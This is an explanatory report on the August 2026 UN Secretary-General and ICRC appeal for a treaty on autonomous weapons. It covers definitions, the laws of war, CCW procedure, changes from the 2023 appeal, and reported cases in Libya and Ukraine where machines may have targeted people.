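# The August 2026 UN and Red Cross appeal for binding rules on autonomous weapons

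## Autonomous weapons, the laws of war and the institutions involved

On 25 August 2026, António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), issued a joint appeal for binding international rules on autonomous weapon systems. They warned that the world was close to a "moral red line", which they described as "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". They asked governments to agree, at a conference in Geneva that November, to negotiate a treaty.

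### What the term covers

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The ICRC uses this definition in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) gives nearly the same one in its *Overview of the issue of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023). The definition does not require artificial intelligence. A weapon can meet it with a fixed set of rules or with no computer at all, and UNODA's *What are LAWS?* counts landmines among the examples. A weapon is still autonomous if the only thing left for a person to do after activating it is to call it off.

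A weapon counts as autonomous only if it selects and strikes targets on its own. A drone does not qualify merely because it steers itself to a map reference, nor does a missile that locks on to an aircraft a pilot has already picked. The ICRC also rejects the common description of autonomous weapons as "deciding" to attack. In its view, a person always makes that decision at launch, however little they know about where the weapon will strike. The weapon "selects" a target only in the sense that something has triggered its sensors in the right way.

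International law has no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, and the wording matters because it would determine which weapons a treaty covers. Diplomats at the Geneva talks use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and they have argued over the word "lethal" and over the verbs in the definition. The *Rolling Text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, a draft that the group's chair kept revising between sessions, described a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no human operator intervening in those tasks. An earlier version had only "select and engage". Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, counted the choice of verbs among the most debated issues of one week's session in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Each verb is a condition a weapon must meet, so adding one can reduce the number of weapons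 covered. A government could argue, for example, that the definition excludes a weapon whose operator identifies the target.

The word "lethal" caused a dispute that ran into the group's last week. The United Nations' transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records a proposal by South Korea's delegate to write lethal force into the definition itself. Panama's delegate argued that the term has no basis in the laws of war, which protect people from injury as well as death, and civilian property from damage. The draft kept the word in the name and added that a weapon still counts if someone can use it merely to injure people or wreck objects.

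In September 2026 the group settled on what its chair called a working characterisation. According to a United Nations transcript of the final day, Türkiye's delegate said for the record that the wording is descriptive and that the text around it creates no new legal obligations. *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* (Burkhalter, 2026) overstates the outcome by reporting it as agreement on a definition.

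### One engagement, step by step

Suppose an army uses a loitering munition to destroy enemy air-defence radars. This is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until a target appears. Some models rely on an operator on the ground to find the target, but this one uses its onboard sensors.

Before launch, someone loads a target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. For a military vehicle, the profile might combine a shape, an infrared or radar signature, a speed and a direction of travel. For a radar, it might be the signal the radar emits. The profile describes a type of object rather than a particular vehicle or radar.

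Then a person activates the weapon. The person knows most at this point. They know the type of object the weapon will attack, any limits on the search area, how long the weapon can stay in the air, and whatever recent intelligence exists about who and what is on the ground. They do not know which radar will trigger a strike, when, or whether any will.

The weapon's sensors measure physical quantities such as heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound and electromagnetic signals. If there is a working data link, a supervisor may see some of this on a screen. Without one, the supervisor knows only that the weapon is searching, while conditions on the ground diverge from what the intelligence described. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told reporters on the day of the appeal that a combatant may surrender or be wounded, and that civilians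 may walk into the area, according to UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls*. At the GGE's final session, Ireland's delegate said that an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it ranges, according to the United Nations transcript.

The software compares sensor readings with a target profile and treats a close enough match as a target. The weapon's user may know the profile well but does not know what the sensors are reading at that moment, and the readings contain no information about legal status. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, when fleeing civilians may be driving trucks of the same shape. The problem is worse with people. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to shoulder one may look alike in sensor data that captures only their movements.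 Darkness, weather and enemy deception can also distort the readings. If the weapon uses machine learning that keeps changing its behaviour after activation, the user may not even know how it matches readings to targets. The ICRC thinks such a weapon would probably be unlawful in any use, because nobody could direct it or limit its effects.

Last, the weapon applies force. The person learns what it hit only afterwards, from a camera or reports on the ground, or never learns. In its advocacy paper *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the ICRC treats it as a defining feature of autonomous weapons that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

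If the radar's profile is replaced with one that describes a human body, the steps stay the same, but the result is an anti-personnel autonomous weapon, one designed or used to target people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) includes in this category any autonomous weapon that is set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, and any whose target profile otherwise represents a person. Guterres and Spoljaric were referring to these weapons when they wrote of a red line. An autonomous weapon that targets a radar and kills a person beside it is not in this category, because it was not targeting people.

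### Drones, software, guns and mines

Much of what the press calls a killer robot fails the definition, and some very old weapons meet it.

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person chooses its targets. Onmanorama (2025), an Indian news site, reported on drone attacks in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson that had killed nearly 150 civilians. The operators watched live video from the drones, picked out visibly civilian targets and dropped explosives on them. They also hit ambulances. These attacks broke the laws of war, but a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover them.

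A decision-support system, which proposes targets to a person who then decides whether to attack, also falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. *Deciding under algorithms* (Geairon, 2026) places such tools upstream of the use of force, in planning, targeting and evaluating what an attack has done. The distinction is clear on paper because the software cannot fire anything, but in practice much depends on what the person does with the proposal. The ICRC, in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, warns that people may rely too heavily on the output. An officer who approves a list of two hundred names without checking any of them has left the choice to the software, yet the system still counts as decision support. Reports that an army "uses AI to pick targets" are usually about this kind of system, and they do not by themselves show that anyone has used an autonomous weapon.

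A missile-defence gun, by contrast, can be fully autonomous. Navies mount these guns, called close-in weapon systems, on ships to shoot down incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to aim at one by one. In automatic mode, the gun detects, selects and fires at targets itself. Few people object to it, because militaries limit how they use such weapons. According to the ICRC, they mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can cancel an attack. The ICRC is worried about a move away from these practices, towards mobile weapons that search for targets, swarms, and a wider range of targets.

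The landmine is the crudest case. Its sensor is a pressure plate or a tripwire, and its target profile is anything heavy enough to set it off. An anti-personnel mine is autonomous "in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it", Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP for *'A moral red line'?* (2026), carried by Al-Monitor. The ICRC also calls mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. Most states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, after judging milder restrictions a failure. AI-equipped drones add the ability to adapt to their surroundings and engage a target that nobody determined in advance, according to Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy in the same article.

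Soldiers and diplomats often sort these cases by the human's place in a "loop", the cycle from detection to strike. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each strike, as with the Kherson drones. With a human on the loop, the weapon strikes without approval, but a person watches and can stop it, as with the naval gun. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation, as with the mine. Having a supervisor on the loop does not exclude a weapon from the ICRC's definition, because the strike happens unless the supervisor acts. Supervision is useful only if the supervisor has time to intervene, and some weapons could select and engage targets too quickly for that.

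States have not agreed on what human control of autonomous weapons should involve. Human control is the general term for the judgement and limits that people keep over a weapon's use of force. Al-Monitor notes that the United States speaks of "appropriate levels of human judgement", while France holds that a human must remain in the decision-making loop.

### Three rules from the laws of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the laws of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. It applies to autonomous weapons, as it does to every weapon, and the states in the Geneva talks reaffirmed this in 2019. Apart from the treaties on mines, it has no rules written specifically for autonomous weapons. Most of the argument is about three of its rules.

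Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. It also protects soldiers who have surrendered or been incapacitated by wounds. The ICRC's working paper gives the example of a bus, which is a lawful target while it carries troops to the front but not once it has gone back to carrying civilian passengers, even though its sensor readings are the same. A tank does not change status in this way, so the ICRC separates objects that are military "by nature" from those that become military through their use.

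Proportionality forbids an attack that the attacker expects to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the concrete and direct military advantage. A radar in an open field and an identical radar beside a full apartment block match the same target profile, but destroying the second may be unlawful even if destroying the first is lawful. The military advantage can also change over time, since a radar that matters a great deal on the morning of an air raid may matter very little a week later. Several states, including France and Germany, hold that the advantage should be judged over the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts that several strikes on radars can count together when they form one planned assault on an air-defence system, but not that an open-ended patrol counts as a single attack.

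Precautions in attack means taking every practicable step to spare civilians: checking the target, warning people where circumstances allow, choosing the less harmful weapon, and calling off a strike when it becomes clear that it would be unlawful. If a family stops its car next to the radar, an operator who can see this and can still abort must abort. The ICRC adds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from taking a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. The commander may have to use a slower weapon if one is available that leaves time to warn the neighbours or call off the strike.

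These rules bind people, and each requires a judgement about particular circumstances. A commander using an autonomous weapon has to make that judgement early. Lawyers disagree about how early because they differ on when an "attack" begins. The ICRC argues that it begins at activation, because only humans can make the legal assessment and activation is the last moment at which a human is sure to be involved. It supports this view with the CCW's rules on mines, which apply from the moment someone lays a mine, before anyone steps on it.

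If the ICRC is right, a commander must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. A commander could manage this for a weapon that targets warships on an empty stretch of sea for an hour, but it is hard to see how anyone could honestly do so for one that targets armed men in a city for a day. The ICRC does not quite call the second case impossible, but it finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which targeting people this way would not carry a significant risk of violations. It also concedes that states disagree about which limits the existing rules impose.

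### Who can make the rules

Neither of the people who signed the appeal can make law. The ICRC is a humanitarian organisation, based in Geneva, whose mission is to reduce suffering in war and promote IHL. Governments listen to its legal opinions but are not bound by them. It takes part in the weapons talks without being a party to the treaty. It can draft paragraphs, as it did in the August 2026 working paper, but only states can adopt them. The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff and can speak publicly and issue reports. Following a General Assembly resolution, Guterres collected governments' views in the United Nations report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) and added his own observations and conclusions. According to UNODA, he has called these weapons "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" since 2018.

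The states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) hold the decision-making power. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties* lists 128 of them as of March 2025. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* explains that the convention is a framework. Its five protocols contain the actual bans and limits, such as those on blinding lasers and incendiary weapons, and the parties can negotiate new protocols. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The protocol on blinding lasers had 111 parties, and the most recent protocol had 99.

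The parties hold a Review Conference about every five years, and the seventh was the Geneva meeting of November 2026. Between conferences they can refer a subject to a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all of them and has a mandate that sets what it must produce and by when. The group on autonomous weapons spent 30 days in formal session from 2024 to 2026 under a mandate to formulate elements of an "instrument", a word that left open whether the result would be a treaty. It could only make recommendations. When its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented its report in September 2026, he told the parties that the next step was up to them, according to the United Nations' transcript of preparations for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The CCW's parties make such decisions by consensus, so a formal objection from any one of them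 is enough to block a negotiation that all the others want.

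## What the appeal says and how it differs from the 2023 one

The August 2026 appeal is about a page long. Alessandra Vellucci, who directs the UN Information Service in Geneva, read it out at a press briefing there on 25 August. Accounts that place the briefing in Brussels probably derive from The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026), although that report places it in Geneva.

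Guterres and Spoljaric made their first joint appeal in October 2023, and they present the second as a renewal of it. "The fundamental concerns remain unchanged, but the risks have intensified," they write in the text the ICRC published. The new appeal is shorter and more urgent than the first, and much less specific about what a treaty should contain.

### The claims about the weapons

Guterres and Spoljaric offer little evidence that the risks have grown. They name no weapon, country or incident and give no figures. They write that advanced technologies on the battlefield are making harm to civilians more likely, but they are referring to modern weapons in general. They turn to autonomous weapons in the next paragraph, describing them as "a further escalation".

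Officials at the briefing were more concrete, according to the record and transcript from UN Geneva (2026). Mélanie Régimbal, who heads UNODA's Geneva branch, said that autonomous functions were becoming cheaper, easier to obtain and easier to add to existing weapons. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC said that the familiar autonomous weapons defend against incoming missiles, while newer ones search for more kinds of target, for longer and over larger areas, including where civilians live.

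Neither official gave figures for any of this. When a Spanish journalist asked how many of the world's conflicts involve autonomous weapons, Gisel said the ICRC had no such figures. States say little about their use, and some weapons can work either autonomously or by remote control, so even when a strike is known, it may be unclear which mode the operator chose. The claim that the risks have intensified is therefore a judgement by people with unusually good access to war zones, and it may well be right, but nobody has measured the trend.

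The claim that technology has outrun regulation is easier to check, at least on the regulatory side. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. Five months before the appeal, the chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch, voiced the same worry, saying, "We will be overtaken by technological developments" (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*).

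Guterres and Spoljaric also write that a race towards greater autonomy is "already well underway", but they do not say who is taking part. Ukraine gives some idea of the pressures involved. Keaten (2026) reports in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* that Ukrainian forces have used ground robots mostly to carry supplies to the infantry and to evacuate people. Ukraine now wants to arm more of them because its infantry is increasingly outnumbered, but it has made little progress. Those robots may well stay under remote control, but an army that is short of soldiers has a reason to want machines that need fewer operators.

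The last of these claims is a forecast that, without new rules, it will become harder to establish who is responsible for errors and breaches of the law. If an autonomous weapon killed a soldier who was surrendering, for example, a prosecutor would have to show what the commander knew and intended when activating it, and the commander could truthfully say they did not know whom it would strike. Human rights groups expect this difficulty in future war crimes cases, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report. In 2023, Guterres and Spoljaric wrote more reassuringly that states and individuals "remain accountable for any violations". The two statements are compatible, because the law can hold a commander responsible in principle even if this becomes harder to prove.

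### Which developers have asked for limits

Guterres and Spoljaric write that states "cannot afford to remain passive" when the scientists and engineers "developing these systems" have raised the alarm and want limits on them. They do not cite a letter or name a signatory, and they could be referring to any of several public letters.

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, released a letter calling for an international ban on offensive autonomous weapons. About 1,500 researchers in AI, robotics and technology signed it, according to Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

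A second letter went to the CCW's parties in August 2017, and the Future of Life Institute (2017) published it as *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. Its signatories wrote as companies building AI and robotics technologies that "may be repurposed to develop autonomous weapons". The World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2017) puts the number of signatories at 116, including SpaceX founder Elon Musk and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. They urged governments "to prevent an arms race in these weapons" and to protect civilians from their misuse (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Manifestos and open letters*, 2018).

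A later letter, released at the opening of a UN General Assembly session, called for international "red lines" on AI in general. Space War reports that more than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Lethal autonomous weapons were one example of a use governments might ban.

These letters show that many people who build AI and robots want limits on autonomous weapons, but not that the engineers who build the weapons do. The 2023 appeal was worded more carefully. It referred to the scientists and industry leaders responsible for advances in fields such as robotics and AI, whereas the 2026 appeal describes them as developers of the weapons. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) goes further, saying Guterres and Spoljaric noted that "even arms manufacturers"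 want legal clarity, though they did not write this.

When a reporter asked whether the industry was aware of the problems, Régimbal recalled "a few calls from industry" some years earlier. As she described them, companies wanted guardrails within which they could keep growing. This makes the calls somewhat less persuasive as warnings, because a warning carries most weight when it goes against the interest of the person giving it, and clear rules can benefit a business. The ICRC argues in its advocacy paper that such rules would give developers clarity, lower legal risk and fewer costly redesigns.

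The people who ask for limits also don't object to military technology as such. The AI scientist Stuart Russell, who has campaigned for a ban, thinks scientists owe some help to the soldiers who risk their lives for them. *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, his article in Issues in Science and Technology, leaves remotely piloted drones and anti-missile systems out of the proposed ban.

### What changed after 2023

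The 2023 appeal, in the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, reads like the outline of a treaty, while the 2026 appeal is mainly a request to start negotiating one.

| Subject | October 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines targeting people | A moral line "that we must not cross" | A moral red line that the world is "dangerously close" to crossing |
| What to prohibit | Machines with the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement; autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects | "Clear prohibitions", with no list |
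| What to restrict | Where, when and for how long people use other autonomous weapons, their targets and the scale of force; people must be able to supervise, intervene and deactivate | "Restrictions", with no list |
| Timetable | Start negotiations and conclude them by 2026 | Start negotiations now |
| Forum | No choice among UN bodies | The CCW Review Conference in November 2026 |
| Artificial intelligence | A growing source of concern, with machine learning as an example | No mention |

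In both appeals, Guterres and Spoljaric mainly called for a legally binding instrument with both prohibitions and restrictions. They also warned in both that autonomous weapons could make war easier to start. In 2023 they explained that governments may be more willing to fight if the weapons seem to reduce the risk to soldiers and civilians, but in 2026 they covered this concern in half a sentence.

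The 2023 appeal described the targeting of people by autonomous weapons as a line "we must not cross", a moral statement that holds whatever armies are doing. The 2026 appeal adds a factual claim that the world is close to crossing that line, which implies that nobody has crossed it yet. This makes the warning more urgent, but a single confirmed case would put it out of date.

The new appeal drops the 2026 deadline because states were about to miss it. Guterres was still asking for rules by 2026 in 2025, according to NE Herald's *Politically unacceptable*. Le Poidevin reports that in March 2026, In den Bosch told Reuters the date would realistically pass without a treaty and pointed out that it had never been part of his group's remit. By late August, four months remained and negotiations had not begun. When a reporter asked how long a treaty might take, Régimbal said that states would set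 the timetable and that it would not happen overnight. The appeal calls 2026 a necessary "turning point" but sets no deadline for finishing, although a UN Geneva video report describes it as a "deadline-driven push". Its signatories therefore avoid a second missed deadline, but governments could satisfy the request by opening talks without ever concluding them.

Guterres and Spoljaric do not explain why they left out the list of prohibitions and restrictions. One likely reason is that the expert group in Geneva had by then produced a draft with the same two-part structure. Gisel told reporters that this draft was a "strong and sufficient basis" for starting negotiations, even though it lacked elements that the ICRC considers critical. A competing list, published a week before the group's last session, might have given governments another text to argue over. The appeal's wording is also close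 to the draft's. Guterres and Spoljaric wrote of "human control" in 2023, but in 2026 they welcomed progress towards a shared understanding of "human judgment and control".

The 2026 appeal drops the 2023 passage on machine learning, which was probably wise. The 2023 appeal described machine learning as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself" and weapons controlled by it as unacceptably dangerous. Taken literally, that description covers any autonomous weapon that recognises a tank with a trained image classifier, even if its software stays fixed after testing. At the 2026 briefing, both Régimbal and Gisel carefully distinguished AI from autonomy.

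The most important difference may be the choice of forum. In 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric mentioned earlier discussions in the Human Rights Council, the CCW and the General Assembly without choosing between them. In 2026 they called the CCW's November conference "the clearest path available" to negotiations. The conference had advantages, since the parties had already spent three years drafting in the CCW and would not hold another Review Conference for about five years. Régimbal added that a decision to negotiate would show that the convention "remains fit for purpose".

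But any one party to the CCW can block a decision. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of civil society organisations, advised states in August that the choice of forum was "less important than starting the process itself", and that they should not let opponents block it. In den Bosch had already warned in March that, if the parties could not agree, some countries might write a treaty elsewhere. Guterres and Spoljaric neither ruled this out nor threatened it. Guterres repeated the request in a video message when the conference opened on 16 November, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’* (2026). Four days later the ICRC (2026) said it regretted that the parties had not agreed a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

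### In use, but not confirmed against people

Gisel told the briefing that autonomous weapons "are already used in the battlefield" (Larson, 2026, *World must rein in autonomous weapons*, AFP). He also said that the ICRC had no confirmed evidence that anyone had used them to target people directly. Both statements can be true because most autonomous weapons target objects.

Gisel's main example was the missile defence of warships, which has often been autonomous for decades. Weapons that target objects can still kill people, such as the crew of a tank. Asked whether autonomous weapons had ever killed combatants, Gisel answered, "yes, of course". He said they had also killed civilians, as incidental victims of attacks on other targets. The use of autonomous weapons that target people had not been confirmed, except for landmines, which the ICRC counts as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

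Such an attack may have happened without being confirmed, since here too it is difficult to tell remote control from autonomous operation. A French journalist raised a media report that an AI-guided drone had killed three Ukrainians on 6 July, but neither official would comment.

Several news reports did not distinguish between using an autonomous weapon and using one against people. Blackburn, in Euronews' *UN and Red Cross warn 'risks have intensified'*, wrote that no use of fully autonomous weapons had been confirmed at all. Keaten likewise reported that the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed their use on the battlefield, although Gisel had just confirmed it. A UN News story from July, Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026), overstates their use, describing killer robots as "already the norm" on the battlefield. Reuters, in The Irish Times, correctly reported that some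 armies already use fully autonomous weapons, such as anti-missile systems on warships, and that no use against human targets is known.

### Not a call for a total ban

Guterres and Spoljaric asked for prohibitions and restrictions. Restrictions apply only to weapons that remain legal, so armies would keep some autonomous weapons under their proposal. Gisel said explicitly that "we are not calling for prohibiting all autonomous weapons systems". The ICRC wants to ban those that target people or whose effects the user cannot adequately predict, and to limit the use of others. Gisel added that nobody was proposing to take missile defences away from warships, or to restrict them beyond current military practice.

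The Brussels Times nevertheless reports that the 2023 appeal asked states "to ban autonomous weapon systems by 2026". JURIST describes the two proposed bans correctly but attributes them to Guterres and Spoljaric. Their 2026 text contains neither ban, and it was Gisel who presented them at the briefing.

Guterres is partly responsible for the confusion. In July, Larson recalls, he said that machines that select a target and take a life "without human control and judgement" must be "banned by international law". A headline writer can easily turn that into a demand for a global ban, as NE Herald did with similar remarks in 2025. His condition about human control narrows the demand, but how much it does so depends on what counts as human control, which states have not agreed on.

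### What an appeal can do

The appeal creates no obligations. Its signatories timed it hoping to influence governments that were about to make decisions. The expert group's final session began the following week, and the Review Conference was less than three months away.

The ICRC believes this sort of pressure works. In *Autonomous weapons*, a submission to the Secretary-General, it writes that it "has helped to create the conditions" for new laws of war by drawing attention to the effects of certain weapons. The ICRC is assessing its own work here, and the 2023 appeal is a more modest example. On 5 October 2023, in Stop Killer Robots' *Landmark joint call* (2023), campaigners urged states to respond to the appeal by voting for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The Assembly adopted one on 22 December and asked Guterres to collect governments' views, which led to the UN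 report of 2024. But the campaigners were already referring to a coming vote in early October, so the appeal may have won support for the resolution without being the reason for it. The appeal's larger request, for a finished treaty by 2026, was not met.

The 2026 appeal asked for less than the 2023 one and was harder for governments to evade, because they would either agree to negotiate in November or not. Its weakness was that it addressed "States" as a whole, although most of the obstruction came from a few. When a reporter at the briefing asked who was preventing the talks from advancing to formal negotiations, Régimbal replied that it was "not a matter of who is blocking" and that all the CCW's parties supported the discussions. Reuters reported that day that Russia and the United States were among the governments that had opposed a new binding instrument.

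## Whether machines have already targeted people

On 24 August 2026, the day before the appeal, the New York Times reported that a Russian drone with no radio link to a pilot had killed three people at a petrol station in Ukraine. In June, a Ukrainian drone-maker had described a test in which drones killed Russian soldiers while nobody was watching. Some experts conclude that armies had already let machines target people by the time Guterres and Spoljaric warned about it.

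Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) states this view most directly in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, published three days before the November conference opened. He counts both incidents as cases of machines targeting people, and thinks the 2024 test was probably the first time autonomous drones killed anyone. People chose an area in the test and a type of target at the petrol station. Software did the rest, so nobody picked out the people who died.

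Others partly agree with him. The cybersecurity strategist Matthew Rosenquist writes in *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (Help Net Security, 2026) that Russia and Ukraine are both using autonomous weapons. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Semafor, 2026) reports that experts believe the petrol station deaths are the first that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. In 2021, Zachary Kallenborn, a drone specialist at George Mason University, drew attention to a possible earlier case in Libya.

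### Libya, 2020

The Libyan case comes from a UN panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on the country. The famous claim takes up two sentences of the panel's 548-page final report, issued by the UN Security Council (2021). On 27 March 2020, the UN-backed government in Tripoli began an offensive with Turkish weapons against the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar, and Haftar's troops retreated. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" then hunted down the troops and their supply convoys. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

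The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone that dives at a target and explodes. STM, the Turkish state-owned company that makes it, advertises that the drone's software can respond to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc."

The panel wrote "or", which left open whether autonomous or remotely piloted weapons struck any given convoy. Its wording therefore gives only limited support to reports in several publications that autonomous drones might have hunted people for the first time. A drone that can attack without a data link may still have had one. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the passage beside a 2021 article from The Verge, a technology site. The article mistakenly applies the phrase "significant casualties" to Haftar's forces in general, whereas the panel used it for his Pantsir air-defence systems. Press accounts also date the attacks loosely to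 March 2020, which is when the offensive began.

The physical evidence shows only that the drone was in Libya. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reports that remnants of a Kargu-2 turned up there, and the panel listed Turkey's transfer of the drone as a breach of the embargo. Identifying such breaches was the panel's job, and it could do so without knowing how anyone had used the weapon. The Kargu-2 has a manual mode and an autonomous one, and Kallenborn told The Verge that it looks exactly the same in both.

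Turkish officials and the manufacturer, STM, denied that Kargu-2 drones had attacked autonomously in Libya. Military sources quoted in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) said the drones had flown to their target areas autonomously, but that operators on the ground then decided on each strike. STM's chief executive said an operator has to press a button, according to The EurAsian Times. Ismail Demir, who then ran Turkey's defence procurement agency, also insisted that humans were in control, but he conceded in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field". All of them had reasons to deny it, but nobody has produced evidence against their denials.

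Kallenborn thought the panel had heavily implied that machine learning was involved, but he said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people". Jack McDonald of King's College London was more sceptical and pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were firing in the same battle, which makes it hard to attribute any death to a drone.

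In *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, judged it "impossible to say" whether the strike crossed the threshold. This was partly because it associated true autonomy with abilities such as ranking objectives or applying legal principles, which the Kargu-2 probably lacked. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon requires none of these abilities and includes landmines. Under that definition, the only unknown is whether an operator picked the targets, and without an answer Libya is the weakest of the three cases.

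### The test near Bakhmut, 2024

New Scientist made the Ukrainian test public on 10 June 2026 in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), and Ars Technica covered it the same month. The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone-maker, who spoke at a press event hosted by his country's embassy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), he said Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in a setting known as "Terminator Mode". The drones were to search an area and attack whatever they found. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said.

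Nobody saw the attack, because the drones had no connection to an operator and sent back no video. Ukrainian pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Other weapons could have killed the soldiers and wrecked the truck in such a heavily contested part of the front, so even the people who ran the test were inferring its result. No wreckage, footage or names have been made public with the story.

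Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the account being believed. He thinks Ukraine should relax its rules, which prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the last stage of an attack, and he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). A story about autonomous drones that work is good for his business. The account rests on his word alone, but it is plausible because he was describing, at an official event, something his government's rules now forbid, and people do not often invent such things about their own side.

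Later writers have tended to omit the doubt. Castellanos-Jankiewicz states as fact that the ten drones killed at least two combatants. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) is more careful, saying the test would be the first publicly reported use of such weapons against people in combat "if confirmed".

If the account is true, the test matters more than the other two cases because the drones were searching for people, among other targets. Whoever launched them also chose only the search area and apparently nothing else.

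### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

Russian drones struck a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. The first reports treated it as a routine strike, and RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026) gave the toll that day as two dead and nine injured. A third person also died, and Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

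The New York Times published the claim about the drone's guidance seven weeks later. Its account relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators, according to *NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza. They had examined the wreckage of several drones of the same type, the Molniya. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Each contained a small commercial computer made by Nvidia. The software was not encrypted, and the experts said it showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

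This evidence is much stronger than the evidence from Libya or Bakhmut. It is hard to argue that an operator was controlling a drone with no antenna, whereas a drone with two modes could have been in either one. Some of the drones had failed to explode, and reporters saw two of them and photographed the computers inside. But the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three, so the public depends on Ukrainian investigators, whose country is at war with Russia, for evidence about that drone. Ukraine had found similar wreckage before July, which makes their account easier to believe.

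According to the investigators, an operator programmed the drone to fly to this petrol station, and near the end of the flight the software was to choose a final target, such as a propane tank. The drone never reached a target. The Insider, a Russian investigative site, reports that it failed to get around a building near the station and exploded. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that civilians were sheltering nearby.

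The drone was not targeting people, and it had few objects to choose from. A person had already chosen a petrol station in a city, where an explosion among propane tanks was likely to kill somebody. A remotely piloted drone could have done the same harm, and Russian drone pilots in Kherson have done worse harm. If the Ukrainian account is right, the strike still fits the definition of an autonomous attack, because no person selected the object the drone would hit.

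### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

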